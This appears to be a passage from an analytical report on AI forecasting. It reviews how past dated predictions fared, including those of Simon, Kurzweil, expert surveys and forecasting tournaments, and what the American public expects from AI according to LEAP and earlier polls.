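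The productivity figures are harder to interpret. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He saw this as the start of a "harvest" after years of investment in AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson also directs the Stanford lab whose tracker, in July, found no break in labour productivity from recent levels. The two findings are compatible, because one good year can easily be noise. The estimate favours those who expect AI to matter soon, but it is far short of a singularity. Output per hour doubles in 26 years at 2.7 per cent growth, compared with 50 years at 1.4 per cent. At Nordhaus's 20 per cent, output would double in less than four years.

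The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter calculate that investment on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This supports the fast view only as evidence of what the firms expect, and they could be wrong. The Wachters note that the firms risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow in line with their investment.

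Figures on jobs support both sides. Revised statistics show that the United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, while the economy kept growing. That is what one would expect if AI were replacing workers, but a sharp fall in immigration also reduced hiring. A more direct sign comes from the information and communication industries, whose output rose in the third quarter of 2025 although they employed fewer people. Fortune quotes an economist at Capital Economics who concluded that AI was making a large contribution. These industries make AI and were among the first to use it, so an early effect should appear there.

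Narayanan doubts that AI explains the layoffs. In every case he and Kapoor examined, the company that blamed AI was also under financial pressure. He adds that the number of radiologists has grown although they use AI enthusiastically, and that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Translation is probably his best example, because the technology was good, cheap and available to everyone, and there was plenty of time for it to replace people. The example is weaker evidence about a system that could also check the translation, deal with the client and do whatever other work the translator moved to.

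## How dated forecasts have fared on both sides

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted powerful AI decades too early, but since about 2022, careful forecasters with good records have expected several achievements later than they happened. Critics often conclude from the early predictions that such dates deserve no trust. Forecasts of test scores have been much more accurate than forecasts of changes in society.

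### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates the remark to 1960, though people usually quote it from a 1965 book. With either date, the forecast had failed by the mid-1980s. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services, and that prediction has held up much better than the date. He had also said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

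Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. A generation later, in the 1990s, most were still outside it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but this bolder prediction probably should not count. Minsky denied having said it, the article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald", and another researcher accused the journalist of making up quotations.

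I. J. Good gave several dates besides his twentieth-century deadline for an ultraintelligent machine. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good deserves credit for giving ranges, but the latest one ended in 2004.

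These men were bolder than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said it would take more than 50. The last group was the largest, and by most definitions it was right, since the 50 years ended in 2022. Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts treated it as a medium-term prospect for a long time afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. AI researchers as a group have therefore not always said that human-level machines were close.

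### Vinge's window and Musk's moving date

Vernor Vinge's forecast is still open, since his window for greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, it will arrive within that window.

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's predictions. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus called this the old prediction with a later date. The two differ slightly, because the new one covers every digital task but leaves out physical work. The deadline moved two years in 28 months, so it was about as far off as before. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each prediction and never got a reply.

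Changing a date when the evidence changes is reasonable. The AI Futures Project does so regularly and publishes its reasons. Musk, by Marcus's account, pushed the date back quietly, which leaves readers with no explanation of the miss and no reason to think the new date is better.

### Why Kurzweil scores anything from 94 to 7 per cent

Ray Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than most futurists. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 he told a blogger that 102 of its 108 predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly so, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calculates as 94.4 per cent. By October he had divided the predictions differently and counted 147. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and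 3 wrong, and combined the first two groups to get an accuracy of 86 per cent.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers rated them separately. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a similar, later assessment of the predictions for 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu gave the lowest score, after going through a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and counting only those that were true as written.

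| Who scored | Predictions for | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | various years | 7% |

Kurzweil's lenience about dates explains little of the gap. He called a prediction essentially correct if it was likely to come true within a few years, but this rule affected only 12 of the 147 predictions, and without it he would still have scored 78 per cent. He defended the rule by citing his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If none passes until 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil thinks that his own vision of the future will have been the right one. That is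 a fair point about the vision, though it doesn't help anyone who needs the date.

Most of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own words. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and as evidence he cited music players worn on the sleeve and a range of clothes with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and marked this correct although he cited a forecast that the leading type would have only 6 per cent of the chip market by 2015. For his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, he counted a few military and specialist products as enough because he had not said that most displays would work that way. Each reading is possible, but he nearly always chose the one that made his prediction correct.

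The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. A scorer who treated the sentence as one prediction would have had to mark it wrong, but because Armstrong split it in two, it counted as half right. Partial credit also affects the score. For 2019, counting only the ratings of "true" would lower it from 24 to 12 per cent.

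The independent scores also have weaknesses. Luu pointed out that most of the volunteers for 2009 rated fewer than half of the statements, and that Armstrong drew heavily on readers of one internet forum. Luu's 7 per cent comes from a different list of predictions, so it cannot be compared directly with the 42 per cent. The volunteers' scores are still the best guide to how an ordinary reader would judge the book, and they suggest that about a third of its ten-year predictions came true. Armstrong thought this was much better than chance, but nobody has established how many predictions would come true by chance in a list that mixes daring and safe claims.

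In the 1980s, when chess computers were already strong and steadily improving, Kurzweil correctly predicted that one would defeat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Many of the predictions he missed came true later than he expected. A reader of Armstrong's results remarked in 2020 that several of the software predictions for 2019, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years, while the hardware had lagged badly. His predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead, also scored lower than those for 2009. He set his date of 2045 forty years in advance, so it needs a wide margin of error, mostly on the late side.

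### Ninety-five predictions and the twenty-year habit

To find out whether forecasters in general do any better, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They kept the 95 about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year: the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it a 50 per cent chance, and the median answer for a group of experts.

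The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most common forecast was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 34 per cent of the predictions they classed as expert and 39 per cent of the rest. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

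That conclusion turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they seem to have read as "expert or not" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Good appeared on both sides of the comparison. After the correction, the groups did differ. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent expected AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47 per cent of futurists and 27 per cent of other AI researchers. The differences may partly arise because people who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it.

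AI researchers and futurists, at least, kept saying "about twenty years" after the correction. People have said this since the 1950s, which is a reason to give such a date little weight but does not show that the next one is wrong. Someone who says "twenty years" every year will be right once, and a 2010 prediction that AI was 16 to 25 years away cannot be tested until between 2026 and 2035. The forecasts also come from a less varied group of people than it seems. Muehlhauser estimated that about 70 per cent of one collection of published forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

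Armstrong and Sotala also gave a general reason to expect inaccurate dates. People become good at judgements when they make them repeatedly and soon learn the results, but nobody had ever seen a human-level machine. They added that people can estimate how long routine work will take but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close, but said that any estimate would need very wide margins. The proof came 14 years later, with AI's help.

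### Whether forecasters expect AI to save them

A popular explanation for why forecasters set dates too early is that they want to be rescued from death. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who expected people to copy their minds into computers tended to predict the breakthrough for around the time they would turn seventy.

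Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. If the law held, the predicted dates should have clustered around the forecasters' expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. That is hardly more than the roughly 17 per cent that would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it.

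The claim therefore failed in the form tested. A looser version, that people like to place AI within their own lifetime, is harder to rule out. But fear of death is not needed to explain that pattern, because a forty-year-old who says AI is twenty years away has placed it within a normal lifetime. Critics who dismiss the forecast as a religious hope need other evidence of that motive.

### Careful forecasters who expected too little

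Sceptics have fewer failed forecasts partly because they make fewer dated ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explains that he published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 to counter what he saw as irrational exuberance about technologies such as self-driving trucks, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day for 32 years.

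The best test of cautious views is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, weapons and other matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

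| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to an event that then happens, but here all four unlikely events happened. All four depended on how fast AI improved, so the chance of their happening together was much higher than the product of the separate probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. The forecasts probably missed because most participants shared one mistaken view of how fast AI would improve. A 2.3 per cent forecast is a quite confident prediction that an event will not happen, and such forecasts should count against cautious people just as Simon's counts against optimists.

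The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median answer was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81 per cent and another quarter said less than 30 per cent.

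OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than a year after the report came out, and the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November. A forecast of 60 per cent by 2040 was not strictly wrong. But if the chance was the same every year for fifteen years, that forecast implies a yearly chance of 1 − 0.4^(1/15), or about 6 per cent. A forecast of 81 per cent implies about 10 per cent a year, and one of 30 per cent implies about 2 per cent. Most people would have expected AI to improve over the period, which makes the implied chance for the first year lower still. The typical expert thought a solution by 2040 more likely than not, but would have been very surprised to see one by 2026.

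The panel's median forecast was that by 2030 AI would reach 75 per cent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier.

### How far researchers moved their dates

Large surveys of AI researchers have produced earlier dates over time, but nearly all of the shift came between 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave an even chance by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, even though the first large language models had appeared since the earlier survey. In 2023, after the release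 of ChatGPT, the answers of 2,778 researchers gave 2047.

A shift of 13 years in a single year means that either the earlier dates or the later one had little evidence to support them. Researchers had been reading about language models for years before 2022, so they probably didn't learn enough in twelve months to justify such a large change. They may have been reacting partly to how impressive the new systems felt to use.

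The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues report that when they asked in 2023 about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, which was 69 years later. That gap is nearly five times as large as the shift in the date for tasks between 2016 and 2023. The two dates should be close, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could in principle do every job. Part of the gap may come from people thinking about society when they hear "occupations" and about technology when they hear "tasks". Neither median should be taken as the profession's settled estimate.

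### Test scores, achievements and changes in society

Forecasting AI has required at least three different skills: extending a trend in test scores, predicting when AI will first reach a particular milestone, and predicting when society will change. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that allows a comparison, because the same people answered different kinds of questions at about the start of 2025. Most of the 421 forecasters were fairly new to AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

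| Question | At the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
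| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and two were almost exact. The worst miss was on Cybench. After reading the forecasters' explanations, Epoch AI suspected that some had ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores in hacking. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such a rule, but its success suggests that a dated forecast of a test score a year or so ahead deserves a fair amount of trust.

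A first achievement is harder to date because it either has happened or has not, so the forecaster has no series of partial results to extend. Chess was an exception because players have ratings, and Kurzweil's forecast was right to within a year, while Simon's had been wrong by thirty. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. Wrong forecasts used to be mostly too early and have lately been mostly too late, so a sceptic cannot correct them by adding twenty years to every date.

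Dates for changes in society have the worst record. Von Foerster's date for an infinite population is the extreme case. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. According to Luu, by 2016 he had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029. Luu attributes the mistake partly to Kurzweil's claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, when it was rising by about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

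The revenue figure in Epoch AI's survey is evidence against assuming that society always responds more slowly than enthusiasts expect. After correction for an out-of-date starting figure, the companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, to $30 billion, and people who already expected fast progress guessed only about half that total. But $30 billion was roughly 0.03 per cent of world output, so missing it by a factor of two teaches a forecaster little about a transformation of human life. The same people overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

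Success at one of these skills has so far been a poor guide to success at the others. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted the test scores about equally well. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. A good record on benchmarks is therefore equally weak support for a date of 2045 and for a claim that nothing of the kind will happen this century. One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030, the last year of Vinge's window, that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

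## What the general public expects

In the most detailed recent survey, Americans outside the field expected AI to matter slightly more by 2040 than credit cards or social media do, but less than electricity. Experts expected more from it, and sooner. Yet in surveys from 2018 and 2023, Americans thought human-level machines might be only a few years away. Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers worded their questions. Many people seem ready to believe in very clever machines, but less ready to believe they will transform life.

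### Who took part in the 2026 survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recent survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people new questions roughly every month. For the first three rounds, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

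Most of the public group had already taken part in long, demanding studies for the institute. The researchers weighted the answers to match the American population by age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and political party, but weighting cannot correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend half an hour on forecasts for $8. Inattention probably doesn't explain the public's answers, because people with a good forecasting record in other studies did not expect systematically more or less progress than people with a poor one.

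The expert group had its own bias towards people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the risks of AI. They made up about 28 per cent of those who replied, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Reducing their weight to match their share of the invitations barely changed the results.

### The scale of technological impact

To measure how much AI will matter, the institute borrowed a ten-level scale from the forecaster Nate Silver, who modelled it on the Richter scale. It is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. Respondents divided 100 per cent among the top six levels according to how likely they thought AI was to reach each by 2040.

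| Level | Technology of the ... | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | a leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | year | the video recorder |
| 7 | decade | credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | electricity, cars |
| 9 | millennium | agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | the rise of humans |

The top two levels come closest to a singularity. Vinge compared the coming change to the difference between humans and other animals, which is roughly level 10.

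The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On average, experts thought the most likely outcome within 14 years was level 8, a change comparable to electricity, and gave it a 35 per cent chance. They gave level 9 a 24 per cent chance and level 10, a change comparable to the rise of humans, an 11 per cent chance. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same.

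| Round eight, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average impact level by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

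The public's views had also changed least in the nine months since the first round, with the average level rising by 0.07, compared with 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. All these answers came before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and people may think differently now.

### Dates for AGI and for eight-hour tasks

LEAP defines AGI demandingly, covering every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

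News reports could easily overstate this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". If there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI comes this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 given that it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. By the same method, the chance does not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

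The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, so the closest substitute is the question about when AI will complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The public's median date of 2037 is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Claude Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours at that success rate before the survey closed, and eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away. If that took until 2037, each doubling would last nearly eight years, whereas METR has been measuring doublings in months. By METR's November estimate, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take about a working week. If the length of task it completes with 80 per cent success is at least a fifth of that, it has already reached eight hours.

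The public also expected less progress than experts on most other questions. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three rounds, all on questions where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant faster progress. The public expected slower progress than the experts in 71 per cent of them, faster progress in 21 per cent, and about the same in the rest. Its median forecast was that AI would help with 10 per cent of American working hours in 2030, against 18 per cent for experts, and that driverless cars would provide 12 per cent of ride-hailing trips, against 20 per cent. The public expected AI to score 50 per cent on the FrontierMath mathematics problems by 2030, and experts expected 75 per cent. AI has since passed both scores.

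The two groups' forecasts still overlap heavily. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would have the faster forecast about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

In an exception to the pattern, the public gave a higher forecast than the experts for the share of 2027 sales of newly approved drugs that would come from drugs AI had helped to discover. The public's median was 2.5 per cent and the experts' was 1.6 per cent. For 2040, the public's median was 15 per cent and the experts' was 25 per cent. The public thus expected the share to grow sixfold between the two dates, while the experts expected it to grow nearly sixteenfold. A belief that AI is already doing a lot, combined with little expectation of compound growth, would produce these answers and may explain a good deal of the wider pattern.

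These forecasts have been too low so far. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the public and superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most.

### Earlier surveys with much earlier dates

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does today. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent thought this 54 per cent likely by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by the method Katja Grace's team had used for AI researchers, the public's forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2026, compared with 2061 in the AI researchers' 2016 forecast.

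Americans gave even shorter forecasts after ChatGPT appeared. In the 2023 round of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the median forecasts were two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. That put AGI in 2025, but the year passed without it by any demanding definition.

The main evidence on the singularity itself is a poll of 2,203 American adults from 3 to 6 April 2023. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that two in five had heard of the idea, and that seven in ten thought the AI tools of the time were capable of achieving AGI. The article defines the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence, which leaves out the change in human life that Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil cared about. The headline also overstates the result, since the figure of seven in ten is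 for AGI. Respondents could also believe that the tools were capable of achieving AGI and still expect it to take a century.

These surveys are three to eight years old. LEAP is the closest recent equivalent, but it measures the same beliefs only indirectly, because its public results cover particular tasks and overall impact.

### Why the same public can look eager and doubtful

Part of the conflict may come from how people answer when they have little idea. They often give a probability near 50 per cent. The first date that Zhang and Dafoe offered was ten years away, so answering 50 per cent for that date counted as forecasting human-level machines by 2028, which looks like enthusiasm. On LEAP's impact scale, somebody with no idea might spread the 100 per cent evenly over the six levels. Their average would be 7.5, which looks like scepticism because it is lower than the experts' 8.06.

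The answers, 54 per cent and 7.25, are quite close to these values. But they are not pure guesswork. In 2018 respondents sensibly gave higher probabilities for later dates. In LEAP's first round the public gave a 43 per cent chance to level 8 or above and 22 per cent to level 9 or above. Experts gave 63 and 32, and an even spread would have given 50 and 33. The public therefore leans towards the lower levels, but less firmly than the gap between the averages suggests.

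The surveys also used different definitions. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines better than the median person, whereas LEAP's AGI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job at a limited price. Such a system might well come many years after one that is only better than average. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that definitions could explain why the public's dates were so much earlier than the experts'. They cited a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans thought human-level AI 44 per cent likely by 2027. But the pilot described a machine about as good as the average person, which is also a much lower standard than in Grace's survey, where machines had to beat all humans at everything. The pilot therefore cannot show how the public would have answered the experts' question. Wording affects experts' answers too, since their dates for "tasks" and "occupations" were 69 years apart.

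People may also have had a modest idea of AGI in mind. In the Morning Consult poll, two-thirds of adults had never used an AI tool. Among weekly users, about two-thirds thought existing tools could come to perceive and feel things. Someone who had just seen ChatGPT hold a conversation could reasonably think that machines were nearly at human level, while also noticing that daily life had not changed much. That person could, without contradiction, expect AGI in two years and an impact like that of social media.

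This modest reading of AGI seems a better explanation than a change in people's views between 2018 and 2026, but no survey has asked the same people the old questions again.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

One LEAP result appears to show that the public is more impressed by AI than experts are. The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the moderate one, an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people, writes prize-winning novels and cuts years of research to weeks or days. The public's average answer for the rapid scenario was 26 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for experts.

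These figures are estimates of what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose each version as the best match. The institute first reported them as probabilities of rapid progress, an error that the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose, in an example based on titotal's, that you think rapid progress is 23 per cent likely. If it happens, you expect 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, you expect 20 per cent of them to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share you should expect is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so 36 per cent is the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20 per cent, the more likely of the two outcomes. A belief of 23 per cent can thus lead to an answer of 36 or 20, and few respondents are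 likely to have worked this out after reading several pages of scenarios. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design by arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" objectively, while a later vote by the panel can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, said the report's five main findings did not depend on this question. That is fair, and titotal agreed that the error did not discredit the rest of the report. On the impact scale, for instance, respondents gave probabilities directly. But the 26 per cent figure does not show whether the public believes in rapid progress.

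A commenter on titotal's post separately objected that even the slow version assumes a great deal of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents who expected less had no lower option. The commenter put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That looks much too low for mental work, since in the slow version AI only rarely solves difficult problems, and in mathematics it has already gone far beyond that. The objection still has some force, because the label "slow" may lead people to treat everything in the description as the least that could happen.

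### Disbelief, dislike and fear

People can expect human-level machines soon without wanting them. The typical respondent to the 2018 survey thought such machines more likely than not within ten years, but only 31 per cent of respondents supported developing them and 27 per cent were opposed. About a third expected the effects on humanity to be harmful, including 12 per cent who thought they could be extremely bad, possibly to the point of extinction. Just over a quarter expected good effects.

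People who believe in AI's potential also seem more likely to fear it than people who doubt it. In Morning Consult's poll, 83 per cent of weekly AI users thought current tools could reach AGI, compared with 70 per cent of all adults. The weekly users were also more worried that AI threatened human existence, and more of them wanted a pause in developing advanced systems. Users may differ from other people in age and interests, so the poll does not prove that using AI causes the worry. The poll is still evidence against treating public alarm as a sign that people think the technology is overrated.

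The public was less likely than experts to expect AI to be good for the country, but it also thought a disaster less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth LEAP round, members of the public gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62 per cent and superforecasters 70 per cent. This suggests that fear of disaster is not the main reason for the public's pessimism.

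The public seems to worry more about everyday life. In round eight, 39 per cent thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 37 per cent expected improvement. Two-thirds thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the experts agreed.

The tenth round, in June and July 2026, gives a better clue to what the public doubts, because the institute asked respondents to take AI progress as given and forecast its effects in both a slow and a rapid case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress was slow, but 500,000 if it was rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but saw a smaller difference between the two cases,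 which means they expected less than the experts did even from very capable AI.

The experts' expectations under rapid progress were modest compared with the singularity forecast. Their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5 per cent a year, with a one-in-ten chance of 10 per cent or more. Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity is 20 per cent. Most groups also expected people around the world to be hardly more satisfied with their lives, however fast AI advanced.

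Surveys differ widely on how favourably the public views AI. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 22 per cent of American men and 12 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A year later, 42 per cent of LEAP's public group did. Pew let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, which may have drawn some away from "positive", and LEAP's group consists largely of people who enjoy long online studies. Either factor could explain more of the gap than any real change in opinion. All these samples are American, so they can't show what people in other countries expect.

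Distrust of AI companies can make people more or less inclined to believe forecasts of a singularity. People who think executives exaggerate will discount the dates they give. One LEAP expert, for example, called the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code "a fantastic dud". People who think executives are reckless may want to stop them because they might succeed. A poll question about trust alone cannot distinguish these two groups. Morning Consult's question about a pause comes a little closer to doing so. Nearly two-thirds of adults who had heard of AGI or the singularity supported a pause, compared with slightly over half of all adults.
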